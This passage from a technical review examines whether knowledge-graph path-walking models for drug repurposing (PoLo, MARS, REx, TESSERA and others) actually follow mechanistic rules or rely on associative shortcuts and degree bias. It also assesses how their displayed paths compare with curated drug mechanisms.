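λ sets the size of the bonus, and with λ = 0 PoLo is the same as MINERVA. For Hetionet, Liu and colleagues supplied ten rules based on the metapaths of Himmelstein and colleagues. Each rule's score is its confidence, estimated from 5,000 sampled paths. The binding rule scores 0.184. A rule that a drug may treat the same diseases as other drugs in its pharmacologic class scores 0.446, and a rule that a drug may treat the same diseases as drugs that share a side effect with it scores 0.058.

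Liu and colleagues tried values of λ from 1 to 5. With λ = 5, the reward for a walk that reaches the right disease is 1 + 5 × 0.184 = 1.92 if the walk follows the binding rule, and 1 if it matches no rule.

PoLo can give the bonus to every walk that matches a rule, or only to those that also reach a right answer. If every match gets the bonus, a walk through the pharmacologic class gets 5 × 0.446 = 2.23 even when it ends at the wrong disease, which is more than the reward for a correct walk that matches no rule. An earlier version of the method, in *Integrating Logical Rules Into Neural Multi-Hop Reasoning for Drug Repurposing* (Liu, Hildebrandt and colleagues, 2020), gave the bonus only for right answers.

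Under that stricter version, the agent can do well without following the rules. Suppose walks that follow the binding rule reach a correct disease 10% of the time, and walks along some unlisted pattern do so 30% of the time. The average reward is 0.1 × 1.92 ≈ 0.19 for the binding rule and 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 for the unlisted pattern. Training maximizes the average reward, so it favours the unlisted pattern despite the bonus.

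The bonus also has no effect unless a walk follows a rule to the right disease. PoLo's agent makes 30 walks for each training fact, and if none of them does this, the training signal is the same as if there were no rules.

### What PoLo's agent did with its rules

In Liu and colleagues' test on Hetionet, 41.7% of PoLo's walks matched one of the ten rules, compared with 36.9% of walks by MINERVA, which had no rules and no bonus for following them. The bonus therefore isn't needed to explain most of PoLo's matches. Liu and colleagues chose metapaths that predict treatments well, and an agent rewarded for predicting treatments will tend to find the same patterns by itself.

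The rules that PoLo's walks matched also suggest that the bonus had little influence. The side-effect rule matched 37.3% of the walks, or about nine in ten of those that matched any rule. Yet its score ranked seventh of the ten, and its bonus was less than a seventh of the bonus for the pharmacologic-class rule.

In *MARS*, DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues (2024) tested whether PoLo follows its rules by rerunning it on Hetionet with a different set, all mechanistic. The bodies of mechanistic rules follow physical or molecular effects from the drug to the disease. This excluded the side-effect rule, which is associative, meaning based on similarity, but the agent still used the side-effect pattern most. PoLo reached an MRR of 0.431, with a standard deviation of 0.035 over four runs, compared with the 0.402 that Liu and colleagues had reported.

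In the rerun, the agent learned the side-effect pattern and reached its usual accuracy without a bonus. The walks that PoLo displays are still the ones it took, but this result undermines the claim that it took them because its developers had supplied the rule. A pharmacologist who removed the side-effect rule from PoLo's list to stop the model from using side effects in its predictions would have changed very little. By contrast, deleting the same rule from AnyBURL would remove its contribution to every score.

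Other teams had already seen signs of this problem. In *Neuro-symbolic XAI for Computational Drug Repurposing*, Drancé, Boudin and colleagues gave PoLo 630 rules that AnyBURL had found in OREGANO, another drug repurposing graph. The agent used ten of them. It followed the most common one about 600,000 times and the next only 21,000 times. Drancé and colleagues describe models of this kind as "transparent by nature", but conclude that the reward should encourage the agent to use different, medically valid rules instead of the most common pattern in the data.

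*Explainable Biomedical Recommendations via Reinforcement Learning Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs* (Edwards, Nilsson and colleagues, 2021), from the drug company AstraZeneca, compared PoLo with MINERVA on Hetionet and two larger graphs. For drug repurposing, PoLo's MRR was 0.479 against MINERVA's 0.463 on Hetionet, 0.167 against 0.160 on the second graph and 0.115 against 0.113 on the largest. All three differences are within the variation between runs.

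Edwards and colleagues also tried giving PoLo better rules. On the largest graph, AnyBURL's rules predicted which genes a drug binds with an MRR of 0.263. PoLo reached 0.250 with the same rules, only slightly above the 0.243 that MINERVA reached without any. PoLo evidently did not make full use of the rules.

### MARS and the missing mechanisms

DeLong and colleagues wanted an agent that would find a drug's mechanism of action as well as its effect. They built a graph, MoA-net, with 300 drugs, 9,301 proteins and 86 biological processes, such as inflammation. The task is to predict which processes a drug induces. The known answers are 1,622 drug-process pairs, mostly from laboratory tests. They used 20% of these pairs as the test set.

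Their agent, MARS, extends PoLo and started with six mechanistic rules. One of them is

induces(X,P) if upregulates(X,A) and interacts(A,B) and participates(B,P)

Here drug X upregulates protein A (makes it more active), A interacts with protein B, and B takes part in process P. The other rules replace "upregulates" with "downregulates", or have zero or two protein interactions instead of one. A walk earned the bonus only if it also reached a correct process.

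Both PoLo and MARS mostly ignored these rules on MoA-net. Their most common pattern was instead

induces(X,P) if induces(X,Q) and induces(Z,Q) and induces(Z,P)

If drugs X and Z both induce process Q, and Z also induces P, then X may induce P. This pattern doesn't mention any protein, so it can't describe how the drug works. It is also useless for a new compound with no known effects, because the first step, from X to Q, requires one.

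The graph's layout makes it easy for an agent to earn reward with this pattern. Its three steps run back and forth between 300 drugs and 86 processes, so the walk always ends at a process. A walk that follows a mechanistic rule has to cross a network of thousands of proteins. Protein-protein links make up about 90% of the links in MoA-net, and an agent that follows a few wrong ones may never reach a process.

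The bonus for following a rule was large, but not large enough to compensate. Every rule in MARS starts with a weight of 0.5, and the smallest λ that DeLong and colleagues tried was 5. At the start of training, a successful walk that followed a rule earned at least 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5, compared with 1 for the associative pattern. At that minimum, an agent earns more on average from the associative pattern if it succeeds more than 3.5 times as often as walks that follow a rule.

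Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut: a model reaches the right answer in a way its designers didn't intend. DeLong and colleagues illustrate it with a network trained to read handwritten digits with only their sums as labels. If the network reads every 2 as a 3 and every 3 as a 2, it still gets 2 + 3 = 5 right. Anyone can check that those digits are wrong, but shortcuts are harder to identify in biology. DeLong and colleagues acknowledge that they can't say whether every associative prediction is a shortcut, since drugs that share one effect may well share another for good biological reasons.

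### Swapping links

To find out what the agents had learned, DeLong and colleagues tested them on a scrambled version of MoA-net in which, as in Himmelstein and colleagues' shuffled networks, every entity keeps its number of links. The procedure, called XSwap, repeatedly takes two links of the same type and exchanges their ends. For example,

- salbutamol upregulates ADRB2, and cortisone upregulates the glucocorticoid receptor

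becomes

- salbutamol upregulates the glucocorticoid receptor, and cortisone upregulates ADRB2

Both facts are now false, and after many swaps the graph has lost most of its pharmacological information. A model that relies on what the links mean should do much worse on this graph.

The agents' accuracy hardly changed. This suggests degree bias, where predictions tend to depend on how many links an entity has (its degree) rather than what those links represent. The associative pattern probably encourages this. A process that many drugs induce has many links leading to it, so a walk that moves between drugs and processes is likely to end there. That process is also a good guess for any drug in the test set, whatever the drug does.

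Degree bias also affects models other than path-walking agents. *Reliable evaluation and learning in multi-input biological association prediction* (2026) calls a shortcut based on degree "pervasive" in this kind of prediction and proposes test sets that control for it. A review, *Explainable AI for Network Pharmacology* (2026), recommends several ways to detect the problem, including testing on scrambled graphs and comparing with a model that uses only degrees. The MARS evaluation includes scrambled graphs but no degree-only comparison. Ranking the 86 processes by their number of known drugs would have shown directly how much accuracy popularity alone can provide.

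The review also warns against treating every well-connected entity as an artefact. The proteins p53 and AKT have many links partly because they are central to cell survival. This caution seems less relevant to the agents on MoA-net, because they remained accurate after the biological content was removed.

DeLong and colleagues then removed the reverse links, which made the associative pattern impossible because it has to step backwards from process Q to drug Z. MRR fell below 0.1. The agents could not follow paths through the proteins even when they had no alternative, so they had not simply preferred the associative pattern to rules they could also use.

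### Learned weights and a smaller graph

The repair has two parts. The first is that MARS adjusts the weights of its rules during training, whereas PoLo keeps them fixed. After each batch of walks, it computes a ratio μ for every rule, which is above 1 if successful walks used the rule more than expected. The new weight is

old weight × (1 + 2α × (μ − 1)/(μ + 1))

where α controls the speed of change. With α = 0.1 and μ = 3, a weight of 0.5 rises to 0.55. In the final experiment α was 0.001, so a single update could change a weight by at most 0.2%.

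A simple version of MARS counts only walks that match an entire rule. If few successful walks do, it has little to learn from. The main version therefore counts fragments of two consecutive steps. The rule shown above has two fragments, "upregulates, interacts" and "interacts, participates". If successful walks contain the first 1.5 times as often as expected and the second 2 times as often, μ is 1.5 × 2 = 3, even if no walk matched the whole rule. The multiplication treats the fragments as independent, which DeLong and colleagues concede is unrealistic for molecular interactions.

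DeLong and colleagues also trimmed the graph by repeatedly removing links between the best-connected entities until no link type had more than 10,000 links. Protein-protein links then made up about half of the graph. If the trimming left the other types alone, these shares imply that it deleted roughly eight in nine protein-protein links.

They measured accuracy twice on the trimmed graph with the reverse links restored, once using all predictions and once using only predictions whose walks matched one of the six rules.

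| Method | MRR, all predictions | MRR, rule-following only | Hits@10, rule-following only |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 0.450 | 0.137 | 0.144 |
| PoLo | 0.387 | 0.198 | 0.228 |
| MARS, counting whole rules | 0.433 | 0.229 | 0.238 |
| MARS, counting fragments | 0.395 | 0.535 | 0.788 |
| Degree-weighted path count | – | 0.508 | 0.780 |

MINERVA scores best in the first column, but when only rule-following predictions count, it has the right process in its top ten for just 14% of the test pairs, compared with 79% for the main version of MARS. This version of MARS can find right answers using the rules it was given, but it doesn't always use them. Its MRR rises from 0.395 to 0.535 when predictions that don't follow the rules are left out, which means that walks outside the rules were putting wrong processes ahead of right ones.

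This time, scrambling the links sharply reduced MARS's accuracy, so its predictions on the trimmed graph no longer depended mainly on degree.

It is less clear which change caused the improvement. The two versions of MARS ran on the same trimmed graph, so trimming alone did not make the agents follow the rules. But the versions differed in λ as well as in their way of counting. DeLong and colleagues tuned each method separately, choosing λ = 10 for the main version and λ = 5 for the simple version and for PoLo. At the starting weight of 0.5, a successful rule-following walk received a reward of 6 in the main version and 3.5 in the simple one, so some of the improvement could come from the larger bonus.

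The method in the last row of the table, a degree-weighted path count, is a more serious challenge to the agent. It has no neural network. It finds all the paths between a drug and a process that match the rules and sums their weights, which are lower for paths through well-connected entities. A path's weight is the product of the numbers of relevant links at both ends of every step, raised to the power −0.4. If the numbers are 4, 10, 5 and 20, the weight is 4,000^−0.4 = 0.036. If the process at the end had 200 relevant links instead of 20, the weight would be 0.014.

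This path count reached an MRR of 0.508, only 0.027 below MARS, whose results varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.020. The paper's significance tests cover the other agents but not this comparison. It can only use the given rules, and a reader can see how much each path adds to the score. For someone who wants mechanistic explanations on this graph, training an agent adds little accuracy and makes the score harder to explain.

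### How far the repair reaches

MoA-net includes 48 drug-process pairs whose mechanisms experts have recorded in the DrugMechDB database. Of these, 33 remained in the test set after trimming, and MARS recovered the recorded mechanism for all of them. For norethisterone, a hormone drug for heavy menstrual bleeding, the path runs from the progesterone receptor to gonadotropin-releasing hormone and on to the secretion of luteinizing hormone. MINERVA failed to connect the drug to the process in longer cases such as this one.

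Even when MARS recovers a mechanism, it may also offer other explanations. The agent makes 50 walks for each test query, and DeLong and colleagues record all the successful ones, which may include other paths to the same process.

The trimming also made the test easier for an agent that follows rules. DeLong and colleagues dropped every test pair that no longer had a forward path of at most four steps, which reduced the test set from about 324 pairs to 100 or fewer. In MoA-net, every forward path of that length from a drug to a process matches one of the six rules, so the rules could explain every remaining pair.

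To check whether the smaller test set explained the improvement, they drew 100 random test pairs from the full graph and found no change in accuracy. This rules out the size of the test set as the explanation but not the selection of pairs, because only the retained pairs had to have a short path in the trimmed graph. Testing the agents on the full graph with exactly the retained pairs would have shown whether selection contributed to the improvement.

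Trimming also discards real knowledge. It starts with the links between the best-connected proteins, so if a drug works through two such proteins, its mechanism may disappear from the graph. DeLong and colleagues have shown that MARS follows its rules only on the trimmed version. They suggest that biologists could choose which links to remove, or that the reward could take degree into account, as in the later agent REx.

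### What the visible walks were good for

A readable walk can mislead. PoLo's most common walks matched a rule on its list and its accuracy was high, but only the rerun without that rule showed that the rules weren't guiding it. MARS's rule weights can also mislead. They affect the reward during training but aren't used to score predictions, so a high weight, unlike a high confidence in AnyBURL, doesn't mean that the rule contributed to a particular answer. DeLong and colleagues also found that rules with "downregulates" often had higher weights than equally long rules with "upregulates", and they could not tell whether the cause was biology or the structure of the graph.

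On the other hand, the walks and weights led DeLong and colleagues to the fault. They had already raised concerns about "guilt by association" reasoning in a workshop paper, *Neurosymbolic AI Reveals Biases and Limitations in ML-Driven Drug Discovery* (DeLong, Gadiya and colleagues), after examining an agent of this kind. In the MARS study, the recorded walks showed the associative pattern. The low weights of rules with two consecutive protein-protein links then suggested that the agent was avoiding the densest part of the graph.

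Visible walks can also expose errors in the data. In Edwards and colleagues' study, MINERVA predicted that the cholesterol drug simvastatin binds the gene UGT1A1, because the graph listed it as binding three other genes in the same metabolic pathways. Experts who read the walk noticed that simvastatin does not bind those three genes, which instead help break it down. The experts could then dismiss the prediction and correct the graph.

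Researchers could have detected the degree bias without any walks, because the swapping test needs only a model's predictions and works equally well on an embedding model. But when accuracy doesn't drop, the test doesn't show which links the model relies on. DeLong and colleagues identified the pattern from the walks, which led them to remove the reverse links and then thin out the proteins.

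## Do the rules and paths match known biology?

MARS recovered 33 recorded mechanisms, but its developers had written the rules and trimmed the graph. A program that finds its own rules selects patterns that predict well, and these need not describe causes. *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?* (Lv, Cao and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from general knowledge. A path-walking agent correctly predicted that the actor Chuck Connors died of natural causes. Its path went through Los Angeles as a place of birth and death, which has no bearing on how someone died, and the answer was right because most people die of natural causes.

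### How often people find a path reasonable

To measure how common such paths are, Lv and colleagues built a graph of 176,524 facts from Wikidata, a public database of general knowledge, and hid 5% of them as a test. About 16 million paths of up to three steps connect the pairs of entities in the hidden facts. That was too many to label, so the team replaced the entities in the paths with variables, which left 96,019 rules, and gave each path the score of its rule.

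Annotators rated up to ten paths per rule as reasonable (1), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0). One rule states that a musician plays an instrument if the musician's occupation uses it. Most of its paths scored 1, such as the path stating that Sheryl Crow is a guitarist and guitarists use guitars. Another rule, which states that a film's cast includes the producer's spouse, scored 0, although it holds for several real films.

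A model's overall score is the share of test facts for which it finds a path, multiplied by the average rating of its best paths. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Method | Facts with a path | Average path rating | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| AnyBURL | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| AMIE+ (a later version of AMIE) | 77.0 | 42.1 | 32.4 |
| RuleGuider, the best path-walking agent | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
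| MINERVA | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Neural LP | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| Best path available for each fact | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

AnyBURL reaches 60% of the maximum attainable score, and RuleGuider, which is rewarded for following AnyBURL's rules, reaches 48%. Part of AnyBURL's lead comes from finding a path more often, since the scores of the paths the two models find differ by only four points. The maximum is far below 100 because some facts, such as a person's cause of death, rarely have a sensible explanation anywhere in the graph.

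The test also depended on AnyBURL, because annotators fully labelled only the rules that AnyBURL had found with a confidence of at least 0.01. In a sample of 500, these rules scored an average of 0.216 out of 1. Based on similar samples, every weaker AnyBURL rule got a fixed score of 0.005, and every rule AnyBURL had not found got 0.069. An agent that takes a sensible path outside AnyBURL's list therefore gets almost no credit for it.

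The effect seems small, because the labelled rules cover over 90% of the paths. Lv and colleagues also had annotators rate 300 paths from each model directly. On these ratings, AnyBURL scored 35.9 and RuleGuider 30.1, while AMIE+ fell to 26.5, below several agents. With samples of this size, the difference between two models has a standard error of nearly 4 points. AnyBURL is therefore probably ahead, but rule learners as a group show no clear advantage on this check.

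AnyBURL's confidences were a poor substitute for human judgement. When Lv and colleagues derived the ratings from them, the models' scores differed from those based on direct ratings by 11.8 points on average, compared with 1.8 points when they used the annotated rules. MINERVA, for example, scored 5.4 with the confidence-based ratings instead of 25.3.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to medicine. Anyone can see that a producer's spouse does not necessarily act in the film, but even a pharmacologist may not know whether a protein matters in a particular disease.

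### Too many paths to read

Healx, a British company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, ran AnyBURL on its own graph of drugs, genes, pathways, symptoms and diseases (Sudhahar, Ozer and colleagues, 2024, *An experimentally validated approach to automated biological evidence generation in drug discovery*). The researchers deleted the direct links between two diseases and their approved drugs, then checked whether AnyBURL could predict those drugs. It predicted 44 of 45 for Parkinson's disease and all 17 for cystic fibrosis, but with a very large number of supporting paths.

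| | Parkinson's disease | Cystic fibrosis |
|---|---|---|
| All short paths between the drugs and the disease | 719,203 | 310,901 |
| Paths that match AnyBURL's rules | 156,254 | 112,276 |
| Paths left after filtering | 34,738 | 44,025 |

Sudhahar and colleagues filtered the paths in four steps:

1. Drop rules that move up or down the hierarchy of diseases more than once, or that use more than two weak links such as "in trial for".
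2. If a drug both treats a disease and is in trial for it, keep only the path with "treats".
3. If the strongest links between the same entities occur in separate paths, join them into one path.
4. Keep only paths that include a gene or pathway from a list that curators have drawn up for the disease.

The first filter removes paths such as one from the antibiotic tobramycin to cystic fibrosis. In that path, tobramycin treats cataract, and cataract connects to cystic fibrosis through the category "rare genetic disease". Many unrelated diseases belong to that category, so the path is no reason to expect tobramycin to help with cystic fibrosis.

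Filtering removed over three-quarters of AnyBURL's paths for Parkinson's disease and about three-fifths for cystic fibrosis. Roughly 800 paths per Parkinson's drug and 2,600 per cystic fibrosis drug remained, which Sudhahar and colleagues concede is too many for experts to review. They expect fewer paths for diseases without approved drugs, which have fewer links in the graph.

Drug discovery scientists also read AnyBURL's full list of rules and selected those that could give biologically relevant explanations for any disease. The automatic filter kept every rule they had selected, so it doesn't discard good rules, but a filter that removed nothing would also have kept them all. To judge how much the filter improves the list, one would also need to know what share of the remaining rules the scientists had not selected.

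The scientists' selection matters because AnyBURL's confidence did not identify the informative rules. One rule that often had high confidence was that a drug may treat a disease if it treats a broader or narrower form of that disease. A rule linking the drug to the disease through a gene and then a pathway had lower confidence but was much more useful to the scientists. Sudhahar and colleagues therefore ignored confidence when choosing which paths to show.

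This choice makes the explanations more plausible but less faithful to how AnyBURL scores drugs. AnyBURL scores a drug by its most confident rule, but the fourth filter removes any path that consists only of drugs and diseases, so it can discard that rule. The expert then sees a gene path that satisfies one of AnyBURL's rules but may not have affected the ranking.

Even after filtering, a path to the right drug can fail to reflect how the drug works. Lumacaftor helps the faulty protein in cystic fibrosis fold properly, but one of its paths goes through acute pancreatitis. Cabergoline relieves Parkinson's disease by stimulating dopamine receptors, but its path goes through a hormone disorder the drug also treats and a signalling pathway involved in inflammation.

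### Gene changes in fragile X mice

Sudhahar and colleagues also compared paths with laboratory data on fragile X syndrome, an inherited disorder that causes intellectual disability. Two existing drugs, the anti-inflammatory sulindac and the asthma drug ibudilast, had improved behaviour and cognition in mice with the same genetic defect. After filtering, the program gave 249 paths from sulindac to the syndrome and 324 from ibudilast.

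The researchers treated mice with each drug for two weeks and measured gene activity in their brains. Several genes on the paths had changed:

| Drug | More active | Less active |
|---|---|---|
| Ibudilast | PDE4D, MEF2C, FOS (not statistically significant) | PENK, AKT1, NPY2R |
| Sulindac | none listed | PTGS1, PTGS2, MAPK3 |

The paper calls this a "strong correlation" between the paths and the experiment. But the drugs came from other models, which do not use a knowledge graph and could not give reasons for ranking them highly. AnyBURL only had to predict them too, so its rules can't explain why Healx chose sulindac and ibudilast. The paths serve as post hoc explanations of the other models' predictions.

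The number of matches is also hard to interpret without knowing how many would occur by chance. Ibudilast apparently changed the activity of 1,335 genes (622 up, 713 down), and sulindac that of 3,215 (1,637 up, 1,578 down). If the experiment measured 15,000 genes, these are about 9% and 21% of the total. At those rates, chance alone would produce an average of three matches for sulindac if its 249 paths contained 14 different genes, and five for ibudilast, the number of its significant matches, if its paths contained 56. The tables list only genes whose activity changed, but a proper test would also count the genes on the paths whose activity did not change.

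Each gene had several chances to match, because Sudhahar and colleagues used two doses of each drug and examined two brain regions. The results for PDE4D, AKT1 and MEF2C come from the lower dose of ibudilast, and the result for NPY2R from the higher dose. Single genes counted as significant if they met an uncorrected P value threshold of 0.05 and a minimum size of change. The paper is also inconsistent about which of two mouse strains received which drug.

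A change in gene activity in either direction could count as support for a path. Ibudilast blocks PDE4, an enzyme that breaks down the signalling molecule cAMP, yet the gene PDE4D became more active. Sudhahar and colleagues suggest that the cells were compensating for the blocked enzyme, as other researchers have observed with a similar drug. That may be correct, but lower activity would also have seemed to confirm the path.

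Evidence beyond the gene matches also supports ibudilast's cAMP path. People with fragile X syndrome have low levels of cAMP, and a drug that specifically blocks PDE4D improved their cognition in a phase 2 trial. The cAMP pathway as a whole also changed in the treated mice (P ≈ 0.0001 after correction for multiple tests). Some of sulindac's paths are much less direct. One goes through clonidine, which treats attention problems in fragile X syndrome and also treats symptoms of substance withdrawal, a condition that involves MAPK3.

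The experiment would be more informative if it also compared genes on the retained paths with genes on the discarded ones. If the genes on the retained paths changed more often, the filter would be selecting relevant biology. Blocking the change in a gene on a retained path would also show whether the drug's benefit depends on that change.

### Curated mechanisms as a yardstick

Researchers can compare paths with mechanisms that experts have already written down, instead of running a new experiment for each drug. In *DrugMechDB*, Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tanska and colleagues (2023) describe a database they built for this purpose. It contains 5,666 paths for 4,583 uses of drugs, covering 1,580 drugs and 744 diseases. Curators wrote the paths from drug databases, review articles and similar summaries, following guidelines for keeping cause and effect in order and leaving out unnecessary detail.

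The paths fall into 297 types by their sequence of entities, so no short list of rules could cover them all. Curators also had to decide how much detail to include, and the database's developers warn that the literature may support several mechanisms for one drug. A path can therefore differ from the curated one without being wrong.

Often the graph lacks the necessary links. Gonzalez-Cavazos and colleagues looked up DrugMechDB's 10,184 distinct links in MechRepoNet, a graph of about 250,000 entities and 9.7 million links, and found only 29% of them. Among the most frequent kinds of link, the graph had 61% of those between drugs and proteins, 40% of those between proteins and biological processes, and 56% of those between processes and diseases. If these gaps were independent, a path from drug to protein to process to disease would be complete only 14% of the time (0.61 × 0.40 × 0.56). The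 graph had only 0.4% of the links from one process to another.

Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had the same problem with the agent they introduced in *KGML-xDTD*. Their graph has 3.7 million entities and 18.3 million links, but only 472 of the 3,327 drug-disease pairs then in DrugMechDB (also 14%) were connected in it by a three-step path whose entities all appear in the curated mechanism.

For test pairs with such a path, they ranked all three-step paths between the drug and the disease by the agent's preferences. The table shows how often a path that matched DrugMechDB appeared near the top.

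| Agent | First | In the top 10 | In the top 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiHop, an earlier agent | 1.7% | 4.2% | 11.8% |
| KGML-xDTD without example paths | 0.8% | 1.7% | 16.0% |
| KGML-xDTD | 5.9% | 19.3% | 61.3% |

The example paths accounted for most of the difference. Ma and colleagues extracted 396,705 of them from the graph, using known drug targets and how often two concepts occur in the same publications. They then rewarded the agent for taking similar steps. Without the example paths, the agent learned to reach the right disease but seldom by the curated route. Even with them, the top path shows the curated mechanism only about one time in seventeen.

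A transparent model can also make the mechanism hard to find. *Hetnet connectivity search provides rapid insights into how biomedical entities are related* describes an earlier study on MechRepoNet, which used a simple regression to weight 89 metapaths. The model generally performed well when its developers compared its paths with the curated mechanisms of 123 drug-disease pairs, but in some cases "hundreds, or thousands of paths ranked above the mechanistic path".

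The same test applies to explainers for GNNs. Gonzalez-Cavazos, Tu and colleagues (2026) introduced DBR-X, which includes such an explainer, in *A case-based explainable graph neural network framework for mechanistic drug repositioning*. To make a prediction for a drug, DBR-X finds similar drugs and collects the path patterns that link them to the diseases they treat. It then applies these patterns to the original drug and runs a GNN on the resulting part of the graph. Its explainer learns a mask over the links, as GNNExplainer does, but also favours paths through moderately connected entities.

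In a test on 20 samples, the DBR-X explainer distinguished DrugMechDB's curated links from other links better than three alternatives, including GNNExplainer. Its ranking eventually included all the curated links, while the alternatives recovered no more than 35% to 40%. The developers attribute the improvement to DBR-X's preference for moderately connected entities. An explainer can therefore find biologically sound paths for a black-box model too, but part of their quality comes from this preference, which the developers added to the explainer, not from what the GNN learned.

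### A language model as guide

*LLM-Guided Monte Carlo Tree Search over Knowledge Graphs* (Jakhar, Dumontier and Celebi, 2026) introduces TESSERA, which uses a language model to judge whether each step in a path makes biological sense. Given a drug and a disease, TESSERA starts at the drug and shortlists neighbouring entities that are well connected to the disease. The language model ranks them, and the search extends the most promising paths. The language model then scores each partial path against competing ones, and the search passes this score back to the earlier steps so it tries the better ones more often. The language model cannot invent a connection, because every step must follow an existing link in the graph.

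Jakhar and colleagues tested TESSERA on 15 drug-disease pairs, with three language models as the scorer. The graph was DrugMechDB's own mechanisms merged into one network. In the table, precision is the share of TESSERA's output that belongs to the curated mechanism for that pair, and recall is the share of the curated mechanism that TESSERA found.

| Unit of comparison | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
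| Entities | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| Links | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Complete paths | 0.27 | 0.33 |

TESSERA finds most of the right entities but only a third of the complete paths. Some of the mismatches are harmless. For the blood pressure drug benazepril, the curated path and TESSERA's path both begin with the drug blocking the enzyme ACE, which lowers the hormone angiotensin II. The curated path then goes through the kidney's absorption of sodium and water, while TESSERA's goes through aldosterone, a hormone that regulates this absorption. Both accounts are sound, but this example scores zero for complete paths. Jakhar and colleagues examined the 15 explanations from one of the language models and found the direction of the drug's effect correct in all of them.

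The test was also easier than searching an ordinary biomedical graph. Entities in the merged network have only two outgoing links on average, and every link comes from a curated mechanism. The language models may also have been trained on DrugMechDB or its sources, in which case their answers would be partly memorized.

A second test used a graph with 29,698 entities and 921,953 links, where a search can much more easily follow a wrong link. Three language models rated the explanations from 1 to 5, using curated descriptions of each drug's mechanism as a reference. The median ratings were 3.7 to 3.9 for biological plausibility and 2.3 to 2.5 for conciseness. But the same three models had scored paths during the search, so the ratings may be biased towards the kinds of explanations these models tend to score highly.

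Comparing the structure of the explanations avoids this problem. When Jakhar and colleagues replaced the language model's ranking of candidate steps with equal probabilities, the search returned 2.5 times as many paths, and the share that ran only through interactions between proteins rose from 13% to 39%. The language model had steered the search towards biological processes, which can show how a change in a protein affects the disease.

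TESSERA takes the drug and the disease as given and looks for a mechanism that could connect them, so we can't use its output to tell why another model made a prediction. TESSERA does not predict treatments itself.

### Rewarding specific paths

REx builds the search for good explanations into the predictor itself. Nunes, Badreddine and Pesquita (2025) introduced this path-walking agent in *Rewarding Explainability in Drug Repurposing with Knowledge Graphs*. It extends MINERVA with a different reward:

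reward = (1 if the walk reaches the right disease, otherwise 0) × (average information content of the path)

In the basic version, the information content of an entity is −log(its number of links / all links in the graph). With natural logarithms, an entity with 2,250 of Hetionet's 2,250,197 links scores 6.9, and one with 22 links scores 11.5. So the agent gets a larger reward for a path through a gene with few links than for one through a category such as "cancer drug". The final version groups similar entities before counting and counts each type of relation separately. REx also stops as soon as it reaches the disease.

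The table shows the MRR of the three agents in tests by Nunes and colleagues. The Hetionet figures for MINERVA and PoLo match those Liu and colleagues published earlier.

| Agent | Hetionet | PrimeKG | OREGANO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 0.370 | 0.359 | 0.220 |
| PoLo | 0.402 | 0.344 | 0.259 |
| REx | 0.427 | 0.376 | 0.278 |

The advantage on Hetionet is uncertain, since DeLong and colleagues got 0.431 when they reran PoLo. Removing information content from the reward lowered REx's MRR to 0.392 on Hetionet and 0.244 on OREGANO but made no difference on PrimeKG. At least on these graphs, rewarding specific paths did not reduce accuracy.

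However, a specific path does not necessarily describe a mechanism. Rare side effects have high information content too, and REx's paths on Hetionet tended to go through side effects. For example, one path in its explanation of why vincristine treats blood cancers relied on the fact that vincristine and the related drug vinblastine can both cause hearing loss. Another path went from lymphatic cancer, which vincristine treats, through the gene TIA1 to blood cancer. Nunes and colleagues found support for these links in the literature. But vincristine works by binding tubulin, a protein that cells need in order to divide, and neither path includes tubulin.

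Nunes and colleagues also compared REx's path types with a "ground truth" and report that eight matched and five others were biologically coherent. This ground truth was the set of metapaths that Himmelstein and colleagues had found to predict treatments, not DrugMechDB. A match therefore confirms that a path type is predictive, which the agent's accuracy already suggests, but does not show whether it describes how the drug works.

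Two life sciences graduates rated ten explanations from REx and ten from MINERVA on a scale from 1 to 5, and both preferred REx's every time. These ratings measure satisfaction, not whether the explanations lead to better decisions. REx's explanations combine several paths and add background terms from medical vocabularies, so the raters may have preferred them for their fuller presentation.

### How many paths are mechanistic?

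Himmelstein and colleagues' final model gave a positive weight to eleven metapaths, the patterns they used as "ground truth". They standardized the inputs, so the weights are comparable. The table lists the metapaths in order of weight, and its middle column gives each one's advantage over shuffled networks in percentage points.

| How the drug connects to the disease | Advantage over shuffled networks | Weight |
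|---|---|---|
| Binds the same gene as a drug that treats the disease | 21.7 | 0.22 |
| **Binds a gene associated with the disease** | 14.5 | 0.20 |
| Shares a pharmacologic class with a drug that treats it | 23.3 | 0.16 |
| Resembles a drug that treats it | 22.8 | 0.15 |
| Treats a similar disease | 17.2 | 0.13 |
| Resembles a drug that resembles one that treats it | 17.0 | 0.12 |
| Shares a side effect with a drug that treats it | 14.0 | 0.08 |
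| Relieves symptoms of the same disease as a drug that treats it | 4.3 | 0.06 |
| **Binds a gene in the same pathway as an associated gene** | 7.6 | 0.05 |
| **Binds a gene that is active in the affected tissue** | 8.4 | 0.04 |
| Resembles a drug that binds an associated gene | 8.2 | 0.002 |

The three patterns in bold are mechanistic, and the other eight are associative. The mechanistic patterns account for 24% of the total weight in the table. The first pattern is arguably also partly mechanistic, because two drugs that bind the same gene may work in the same way. Counting it as mechanistic would raise the share to 42%.

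Associative patterns dominate because they predict better. The pattern closest to a textbook mechanism, in which a drug lowers the activity of a gene that the disease raises, did only 1.7 points better in the real network. The reverse pattern, in which the drug raises the activity of a gene that the disease lowers, did 1.1 points better, and the final model uses neither pattern.

Path-walking agents show a similar preference, but it varies with the graph. On Hetionet, both PoLo and REx used the side-effect pattern most often. On PrimeKG, REx produced many paths containing only drugs and the diseases they treat, while on OREGANO it mostly used paths through genes. Tu, Sinha and colleagues (2024) also observe in *Drug Repurposing using consilience of Knowledge Graph Completion methods* that path-based methods "heavily weigh the relatedness of drugs".

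No study has had experts classify a random sample of paths from several rule learners, so the general percentage that matches known biology is unknown. On Hetionet, an estimated quarter to two-fifths of the predictive weight is mechanistic. Far fewer displayed paths will probably match a curated mechanism exactly, since KGML-xDTD's top path did so only 5.9% of the time.

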